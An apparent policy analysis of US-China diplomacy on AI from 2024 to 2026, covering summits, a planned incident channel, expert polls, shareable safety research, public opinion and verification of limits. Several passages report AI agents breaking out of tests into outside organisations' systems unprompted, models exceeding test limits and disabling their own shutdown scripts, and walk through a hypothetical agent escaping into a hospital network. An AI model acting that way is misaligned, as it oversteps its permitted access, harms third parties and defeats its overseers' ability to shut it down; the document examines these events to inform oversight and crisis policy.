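The Asia Society's analysts blame both sides. They think neither delegation came from an institution that could test frontier models or had authority over them. Beijing could fix a problem with its own delegation by sending engineers next time, but if the analysts are right, engineers would achieve little unless someone in the room had the power to act on what they said. Different staffing might not have changed the subject either, since Beijing most wanted to discuss the chip restrictions.

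In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific thing about AI that the two governments agreed on in the Biden years. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. Each wanted to keep human control anyway, and their officials negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement would make a public reversal embarrassing, but it probably changed neither country's plans.

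The same month, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members are government bodies that study AI risks and compare ways of testing advanced models. The network was the main forum for comparing government tests, but the organisers did not invite China, one of the two countries that build the most capable systems.

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump returned to office in January 2025. For most of the next year, according to Geopolitechs, the two governments' negotiations about AI were really about chips and compute. Fortune (2025) reported that when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi named AI as a subject on which the countries could work together, along with others such as telecoms fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and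 Trade Relations* (2025) began its list of results with fentanyl, rare earths and Chinese retaliation against American chip companies.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it was withholding Mythos because of its hacking ability. On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement the turning point. Geopolitechs says that Mythos may have been one very important reason.

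According to Geopolitechs, an American model's skill at hacking gave Washington a reason to talk to Beijing because the policies it would need in response would work better if China did something similar. Reviewing such models before release would slow American companies down and let Chinese ones catch up. Keeping the models away from criminals and terrorists would do little good once an equally capable Chinese model was available. The short gap between American and Chinese models also made this urgent. Amodei estimated that Chinese systems were six to twelve months behind Mythos. The US government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reportedly put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the best American ones.

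Mythos explains the change in Washington better than the one in Beijing. Xi had listed AI as a subject for cooperation more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Chinese officials then had their own reason to talk, because Anthropic had left Chinese institutions out of its programme for using Mythos to repair software and had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The evidence that Mythos caused the change in Washington is mostly timing, and AI might have been on the agenda of a presidential visit anyway.

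After the summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Asia Society found it telling that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit while Washington issued no matching statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opened with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and plans for further visits.

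Observers disagreed about how much this achieved. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that the summit's new Board of Trade was for "non-sensitive goods", which left out AI and advanced chips. It described the new boards as a way to manage the relationship, not a settlement. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. Both readings can be true because the governments kept AI out of their trade bargaining and gave it separate talks. Sheehan recommends roughly the same approach, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, who would also keep chips and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

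### The July incidents and the Washington summit

The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in July 2026, and that other models, including one from China's Moonshot, later exceeded the limits of their own tests. Nobody had ordered the break-ins, so one government might urgently need to explain such an event to another. Beijing could not easily dismiss the problem as American, because a Chinese model had also exceeded its limits.

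The July incidents seem to have influenced what Washington asked for. In May Bessent had talked about non-state actors getting hold of models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The Wall Street Journal had reported before the May summit that the talks might cover models that behave unexpectedly, so the incidents probably turned a possible topic into a specific proposal.

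China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva. Officials held the New York meeting as part of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Trump sounded much less interested in public. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, a few hours before he appeared with Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. At that appearance, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Trump later told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. The newspaper also reported him saying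 both that he and Xi had talked about AI at length and that they had not spent much time on it, which makes his account hard to interpret.

The written results were clearer. In May only Beijing had announced the dialogue, but this time both governments said, in nearly the same words, that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. AI was seventh of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

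Each government added claims that the other did not confirm. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence". Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together. That would be a larger commitment than exchanging views. A Chinese spokesman then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and said that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump had rejected much the same idea at the United Nations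 six days earlier.

### Shenzhen and the plans for Miami

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In their written account, Chinese officials said both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's report appeared.

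The promise about military AI comes from an interview Bessent gave to the television channel CNBC the next day. Neither government included it in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would apply to a drone choosing its target, but the second might apply only to the order to send out the drones. He did not say what counts as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

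Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it". He was not describing his talks with Xi, and a government can consistently oppose global rules while making a promise to one other country. Together, the two positions suggest that Washington will accept understandings with Beijing but not the United Nations framework that Beijing says it prefers.

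| Summit in 2026 | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Spoken: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Official statement: an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | Written: a dialogue, with the next exchange "by November", and an incident channel | Written: a dialogue, with the next exchange "in November", and an incident channel |
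| Shenzhen, November | Spoken: humans involved in military decisions | Written: greater cooperation on AI |

Beijing made a general official statement about AI after each of the three summits. Bessent made the more specific promises in May and November in spoken remarks, which makes them easier to drop and harder for Chinese officials to hold Washington to.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the White House's promise of an exchange "by November" to refer to the leaders' own meeting, in which case the Shenzhen summit was the round. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described a separate dialogue on AI scheduled for that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* dated the first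 meeting of the Board of Trade to 13 November but mentioned no equivalent for AI. Officials may have met without announcing it. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent had promised requires specialists to meet, and the leaders would not have done it themselves at the summit.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time since May at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Neither that report nor Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* mentions AI as a subject. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that by July Washington had cut back the formal G20 agenda and was treating the event as a backdrop for the two leaders. That leaves room for AI, but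 trade will probably come first because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent late on a Friday. Without being told to, the agent gets out of the test and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, where the patient records system stops working. The new channel can help only if several things happen quickly.

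The company must first notice the incident and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. China already has such a rule for serious cybersecurity incidents. The White House accord is voluntary, and under California's law on frontier models, SB 53, companies report critical incidents to a state office. OpenAI waited 30 days after discovering the Australian breach to tell Australia. With a similar delay in the Chengdu case, Chinese investigators would probably have found the intruder and traced it to the United States on their own.

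American officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Officials would then call as soon as they knew the agent was inside the hospital's network. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, the call would come only after the records system had failed, when the hospital already knew something was wrong. The lower threshold gives earlier warning but could produce so many minor reports that officials stop reading them carefully. A workable rule might require a quick technical notice for any break-in and a call between senior officials if people could be hurt. Melanie Sisson of the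 Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

Someone suitable must also be on duty in Beijing. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. A diplomat could pass on a message on a Friday night but could not tell the hospital what to disconnect. An engineer could tell the hospital but might be unable to reach the Chinese security services before they decided the country was under attack.

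The message has to be useful without revealing too much. Chinese officials would want to know which model was involved, what it can do and how it got in. American officials would be reluctant to answer, especially if the agent had used a software flaw that US intelligence agencies also knew about. Chinese officials, in turn, might not want to reveal how they detected the agent or what else was on the network. Coe and Vaynman describe a larger version of this trade-off in arms control. The first message could be limited to which systems the agent had reached, when, and how the hospital could shut it out. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

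The hardest part is convincing Beijing that the break-in was an accident, because a spy whose operation had been discovered would also say that a test had gone wrong. A real attacker would rarely send a warning before the hospital had noticed anything, with enough detail to remove the intruder, because that would end the attack. The same message sent three weeks later, after Chinese investigators had found the evidence, would have almost no credibility. A domestic rule requiring fast reporting therefore does more to make the channel credible than a better telephone line would.

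The governments have not publicly defined most of this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents related to national security, and it is unclear whether one involving a hospital's records would count. Sisson distinguishes between accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and the published commitments leave open whether the channel covers both. It is also uncertain whether Beijing would answer in a crisis, since its military did not take the American call about the balloon in 2023.

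### Who can speak for each government

It is hard to settle who would answer the call, because neither country has one body that can both evaluate frontier models and commit the state. The Asia Society's analysts call this the expertise-authority gap. The agencies that understand the models well enough cannot give orders. The analysts see this as one reason a leader's approval can open a channel without creating a lasting process.

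In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot block a release. Its political position is also unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence and considerable AI expertise, but an intelligence agency that carries out cyber operations is an awkward choice for a first meeting with Chinese officials. The Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency have valuable but narrow experience from testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.

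An executive order of June 2026 starts to connect these bodies. It sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, and several agencies are competing to lead the process. The Treasury runs the dialogue with China because the dialogue grew out of the trade talks, which Bessent leads. He has the president's confidence, but the Asia Society notes that his department has not traditionally had a role in AI and that his staff is small.

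China has a similar problem. The cyberspace regulator approves chatbots, the industry ministry sets technical standards, the state planning commission directs investment, and the security services and the army have their own interests. The foreign ministry speaks for China at international AI meetings but cannot direct any of these bodies. The closest thing to an American-style institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that appeared in February 2025. Some of its members test models, but the association does not, so CAISI has no obvious counterpart.

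MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who helps oversee the cyberspace regulator. But the official who met Bessent in September was He Lifeng, who is responsible for finance and trade. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials with access to their leaders, so they can agree that a channel should exist, but neither could do much in the Chengdu case. Bessent would depend on CAISI to explain what the agent was doing and on the company to stop it. He Lifeng would have to persuade the security services, which do not report to him, to treat the break-in as an accident.

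The Asia Society treats bureaucracy as only part of the explanation and calls distrust and competition fundamental. Some agreements hardly need the missing body. For example, Biden and Xi could say that humans should control nuclear weapons without consulting anyone who tests models. The problem grows as the talks become more technical, because exchanging testing methods requires people who test models, and a common threshold for dangerous abilities requires someone who can make companies respect it. The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years. It suggests starting with risks that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and hopes that the dialogue will push each government to decide who is in charge.

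### Cooperation or only communication

In three years of talks, the two governments have produced two statements about human control, a dialogue whose November round may or may not have happened, and an incident channel that they have not publicly defined. None of this has required either country to build, test or deploy AI differently. The talks also depend on a few people, and the Geneva channel ended when Biden's officials left. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers doubt American commitments will last and worry that Congress or a change in domestic politics could undermine any agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

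A more hopeful reading is that the talks are progressing. In October 2025 AI was one item on a list that Xi read out in Busan, and eleven months later both governments made a written commitment on it. Contact also continued after Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, whereas in 2022 China suspended talks on several subjects over a visit to Taiwan. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. MacCarthy and Schonander would not count the lack of binding limits as a failure, because they think the dialogue should be an exchange of good practice rather than a negotiation. But McGuire wants the talks to aim for some constraints on both countries,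 so by his standard they have barely started.

The sceptic describes the record so far more accurately. Neither government has publicly identified a test, rule or deployment that it changed because of something the other told it. But sharing information is still coordination, even if it is the weakest form, and a working incident channel would go further. The governments could show that they are serious by naming the offices at each end of the channel and defining what counts as an incident, without revealing any secrets. The best evidence would be a warning that one government sent before the other had noticed a problem, though they might well not disclose it.

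## Which topics and research experts think the rivals could share

Even a working incident line would not settle what American and Chinese officials should discuss between emergencies. Researchers have tried to answer this by polling people who have sat in such meetings, comparing the two countries' policy documents, and working out what a rival could learn from joint research. Where these efforts agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both the document comparison and the analysis of joint research, and the poll took some of its topics from the document comparison.

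### A poll of former negotiators and safety experts

For a poll published in September 2026, Kimmel asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues. Everyone scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could make real progress on it) and for value (its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

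Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. That choice is slightly surprising, because Kimmel notes that it would take close cooperation. Companies in both countries run much of the same open-source software, so a fix helps everyone, but a flaw that one government reveals before it is fixed could also be used in an attack. The safety experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

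When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that AI models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align on them. Loss of control is not among the four, although the shared danger of it is the main argument for coordinating at all.

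Kimmel found the thirteen participants through professional contacts and a few referrals, so their answers cannot show what experts in general think. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 2 to 4, the average would rise by 0.29, which could easily move a topic past the middle of the scale. The exact order of the topics therefore means little. The gap between the two groups is more reliable because it appeared on nearly every topic, but the same six people gave the higher scores each time, and one or two optimistic respondents could have raised them all. All seven officials were American, so their scores are partly guesses about Beijing, and former Chinese negotiators might have guessed differently.

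A poll like this is useful for finding disagreements that need explaining. The disagreement here probably comes mostly from the two groups' different experiences. The officials have watched talks collapse over Taiwan and other matters unrelated to the agenda, whereas people in unofficial dialogues mostly meet Chinese experts who chose to come. The officials may be better judges of what a government meeting can achieve, and the safety experts of which dangers matter.

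Kimmel also reports an objection from American hawks that applies even to the feasible topics. Beijing may gain from slow talks, because nothing changes while they continue, and both governments may want a meeting mainly to look responsible or to fill out a summit document. Kimmel proposes starting with easy exchanges of information in one working group before moving to technical cooperation, which would at least make a lack of progress visible.

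### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement in documents that governments and companies wrote for domestic readers. The team collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and left out international declarations. Researchers read the originals line by line and tagged passages by the risk or governance method they addressed, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI rules at Georgetown University. This produced 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. Two authors then separately judged the overlap on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion.

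| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
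| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as compute; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong agreement is on largely uncontroversial subjects, since every government wants products that work. The subjects with moderate agreement are more useful to a negotiator. For example, documents from both countries mention dangerous chemicals but treat the problem differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could learn to refuse the forbidden words and still help a chemist who asked careful questions. The Chinese standards committee TC260 put chemical and biological weapons into a 2024 draft of a safety standard and took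 them out of a later one.

Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar difference over audits. American companies had promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, partly because independent testers find problems the developer missed. A paper from the Chinese company Alibaba treated outside testing as an option for firms that could not do the testing themselves. The two countries agreed more clearly that developers must protect a model's trained parameters from theft. Some Chinese documents discussed AI evading human control, but American ones did so far more often.

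The American half of the comparison is badly out of date. Nine executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump has since rescinded the most important of them, Biden's order. The Chinese half is also out of date, but the change there is more hopeful. TC260's framework of September 2026 describes models that disable their own shutdown scripts, so a new comparison would probably find more Chinese concern about loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues also published no measure of how consistently different readers tagged the same text, so the line between "moderate" and "weak" depends on their judgement.

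They would send reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies, and do not claim that the two governments should discuss whatever they agree on most. They would have the governments discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Kimmel's respondents favoured mostly the same subjects.

### Which safety research is safe to share

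After choosing a topic, a government still has to decide how much it can safely say about it. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against four dangers that could arise if researchers from rival states worked together. Their results might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help one rival catch up with the other. The work might also expose secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

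| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

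Protocols are written statements of good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting models from theft. They score best because they record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries. A shared definition of an incident would still be immediately useful for the channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up.

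Research on verification also looks fairly safe, because confirming how much compute a developer used doesn't improve the model. But designing a check that runs on chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing the work in public and paying outsiders who find such flaws.

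Experts are warier of sharing evaluations. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires knowing a good deal about how to build one, and a joint project could pass that knowledge on. Tests for false or biased answers do not have this problem, and neither does research into why tests mislead, for example because the questions were already in a model's training data.

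Infrastructure, the shared equipment and software for safety research, is the least suitable area for cooperation. Scientists could use a joint computing cluster to study how models fail, but one partner could also use it to train a dangerous model. Testing software is less risky, and governments already share some of it with their allies.

These ratings are informed opinions, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh each area's benefits against its dangers. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain nothing new, so an official who only wanted to avoid leaks would end up sharing the least useful material. Joint evaluations would expose the most on the topic that did best in Kimmel's poll, weapons that AI might help someone make. Part of Bessent's proposal would also expose a lot if the testing methods he wants to exchange include tests for dangerous capabilities.

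Scientists in the two countries have already worked together for years without asking either government for a strategy. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign author.

### Why safety research can help a rival

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it is to separate safety from capability. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model better at doing what users ask, which is what customers pay for.

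Testing has a similar side effect. To learn how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator has to draw out its best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill into a model a way to measure progress.

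Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a rival should have a technique if it makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. To judge this rule with invented numbers, suppose the best Chinese model has a 4% chance of causing an accident that harms people abroad, and that this chance rises in proportion to the model's capability.

| Effect of the shared technique | Chance of an accident afterwards | Gain in Chinese capability |
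|---|---|---|
| 25% safer, 2% more capable | 3.06% | 2% |
| 5% safer, 5% more capable | 3.99% | 5% |
| 2% safer, 25% more capable | 4.90% | 25% |

Sheehan's technique removes almost a quarter of the risk. This result assumes that risk rises in proportion to capability, but it doesn't depend much on that assumption, since the extra 2% of capability would have to raise the risk by a third to cancel the benefit. A technique that improves safety and capability equally leaves the risk almost unchanged and still makes the rival more capable.

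But American officials also care about their lead. Suppose the best American model, which already uses the technique, scores 100 on a capability scale, and the best Chinese model scores 94. Sharing the technique would raise the Chinese score to 95.9 and remove nearly a third of the American lead. If the Chinese model scored 70 instead, its score would rise to 71.4, and hardly anyone in Washington would mind. Sheehan's rule is therefore hardest to accept in a close race, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. In the formal model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a narrower gap can even lead both sides to cut corners on safety, offsetting some of the benefit.

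Nobody can yet measure safety well enough to say that a technique makes a model 25% safer, so officials would have to rely on specialists' judgement. Sheehan says anyone running such exchanges must watch the balance closely, and that if technical details seem too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan argues for safety in parallel because even the leading AI scientists in California and Shanghai don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Until they do, he thinks getting each country to improve, for its own sake, at building AI safely matters much more than getting the two to agree to do the same things.

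Contact between the governments would then make AI systems in both countries safer, which lowers the chance of an accident that crosses borders. Each government would also learn what the other was doing about safety. Sheehan argues that leaders who lack this information will assume the other side has given up on precautions in order to win.

Sheehan expects each country to have something to teach the other. Frontier safety research is more established in the United States, so American specialists could explain how they test for dangerous new abilities. Chinese officials have four years' experience of making companies register and test their models, and Sheehan thinks they did so without dramatically slowing innovation. He does not want Washington to copy rules that conflict with free speech, but he thinks it could learn from how China runs its system. If Chinese officials only wanted to trade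 cooperation on safety for chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrower version of this idea. They want specialists from government agencies to meet often about a short list of risks that can be treated as technical problems: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliability, such as defective code that could bring down critical infrastructure. The specialists would compare how they test models for these risks before release and how they keep models inside a safe environment. They could also work on securing open-weight models, a problem no one has solved. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn Washington not to press Beijing to give up such models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry and Washington itself encourages open models.

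Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to aim even for shared norms. They would have the two sides discuss red lines or limits on releasing models only after a gradual process had restored some trust. In July 2026 they thought Paul Triolo was too ambitious in proposing a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as biosecurity and model theft. Two months later the governments agreed to set up an incident channel but announced no red lines, so Triolo and his critics were each partly right.

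### Whether safety in parallel is too weak

An obvious objection to safety in parallel is that it does nothing about the race itself. A country acting only in its own interest will take too few precautions when much of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Suppose a precaution costs a country $6 billion and prevents $10 billion in expected harm, half of it at home and half in the rival country. The country would spend $6 billion to save itself $5 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution, and its rival reasons the same way. If both took it, each would spend $6 billion and avoid $10 billion in expected harm. The usual remedy for this prisoner's dilemma is a deal in which each country takes the precaution on the condition that the other does too, but safety in parallel rules out such deals.

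Exchanging information can still change the result. If American researchers explain a method that reduces the burden of the precaution from 6 to 4, China will take the precaution in its own interest. Evidence that the harm at home would be 7 instead of 5 would have the same effect. Safety in parallel should therefore work for precautions that are easy to take and for dangers that a government has underestimated at home, but fail for burdensome precautions. A company might run a better test before releasing its model if the test takes a few days, but no exchange of methods would make it easy to hold back a leading model for six months. Anyone who believes that only pacing can keep AI under control has good reason to find Sheehan's proposal inadequate.

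Its defenders can reply that the stronger remedy isn't available while neither government can check the other's restraint. A true loss of control could also do so much damage in the country where it began that the government there would be very careful out of self-interest alone, if it believed in the danger. Persuading one government might also help with the other, since caution spreads between rivals in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. But carelessness spreads in the model too, and a dialogue might reveal how little the rival was worried.

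Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He does not say what evidence should lead them to do so, and the slow pace of the first US-Soviet arms talks suggests that adapting quickly may be hard. The best argument for starting small is that it could speed up later negotiations, because officials who had spent a few years comparing tests would know what terms a limit should include and whom to call about it.

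### What the two publics think

Both publics are open to cooperation in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans support a policy of cooperation and engagement with China. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) found that in 2025 most Chinese respondents wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment.

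Americans' views on working with China on AI depend heavily on the question. In September 2026 YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters, on behalf of NTI and the communications group ReThink Media, to choose between working with China to reduce AI risks and winning the AI race as soon as possible. China Review News Agency's *民意反差* (2026) reports that 85% chose to work with China. But in YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May poll of 1,068 adults, only 10% said American companies should "share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies", while 53% said they should not and the rest were unsure. Support for sharing medical research was much higher, at 39%.

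Exchanging safety methods is a way to reduce risk with China, but it also gives Chinese companies AI research, so a politician could cite a poll for or against it. The September question also came from groups that favour such cooperation, and the alternative it offered to working with China was reckless speed, which few people would choose. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, found more modest support even for working with friendly countries. Of 1,007 likely voters, 55% backed coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it.

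Polls on the trade-off between safety and the race are similarly mixed. In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 81% would put safety before staying ahead, but 69% still thought it important to keep competing with China (elbalad.news, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents to a Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down if it might mean falling behind. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

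The best comparison of public opinion in the two countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed pairs of imaginary AI rules to about 2,000 people in each of seven countries and asked which they preferred. The rules varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would run them, and whether they were national or international. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but that result could be due to chance.

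Chinese respondents also seem to worry less about losing control of AI than about the United States. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 adults by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asked people to rate how threatening various dangers were to China from 1 to 5. Uncontrolled general or super AI scored 2.86, the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields 3.05, and strategic competition with the United States 3.60. Nearly 79% agreed that Washington was trying to contain China's rise. People in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters, but that wouldn't obviously make them play down the dangers of AI.

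Researchers' opinions would be the most relevant to joint research, but there is little evidence of what they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying AI experts in both countries about which risks they see and which remedies they think most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but perhaps some unexpected agreement between experts on opposite sides.

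## Whether either side could check the other

Neither government is likely to accept a limit on AI development that it cannot check, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a battleship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and store in a small room. Two data centres full of identical chips look alike from outside, even if one is running a model for customers and the other is training a forbidden one. R Street's objection that a compliant programme looks like a cheating one is much stronger for finished models than for the hardware used to train them.

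### What inspectors could count

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. A scientific advisory board argues in the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that computing power is one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers cannot do without it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers tracking other resources, but electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to Plan A, notes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design the chips and only a few factories can make them.

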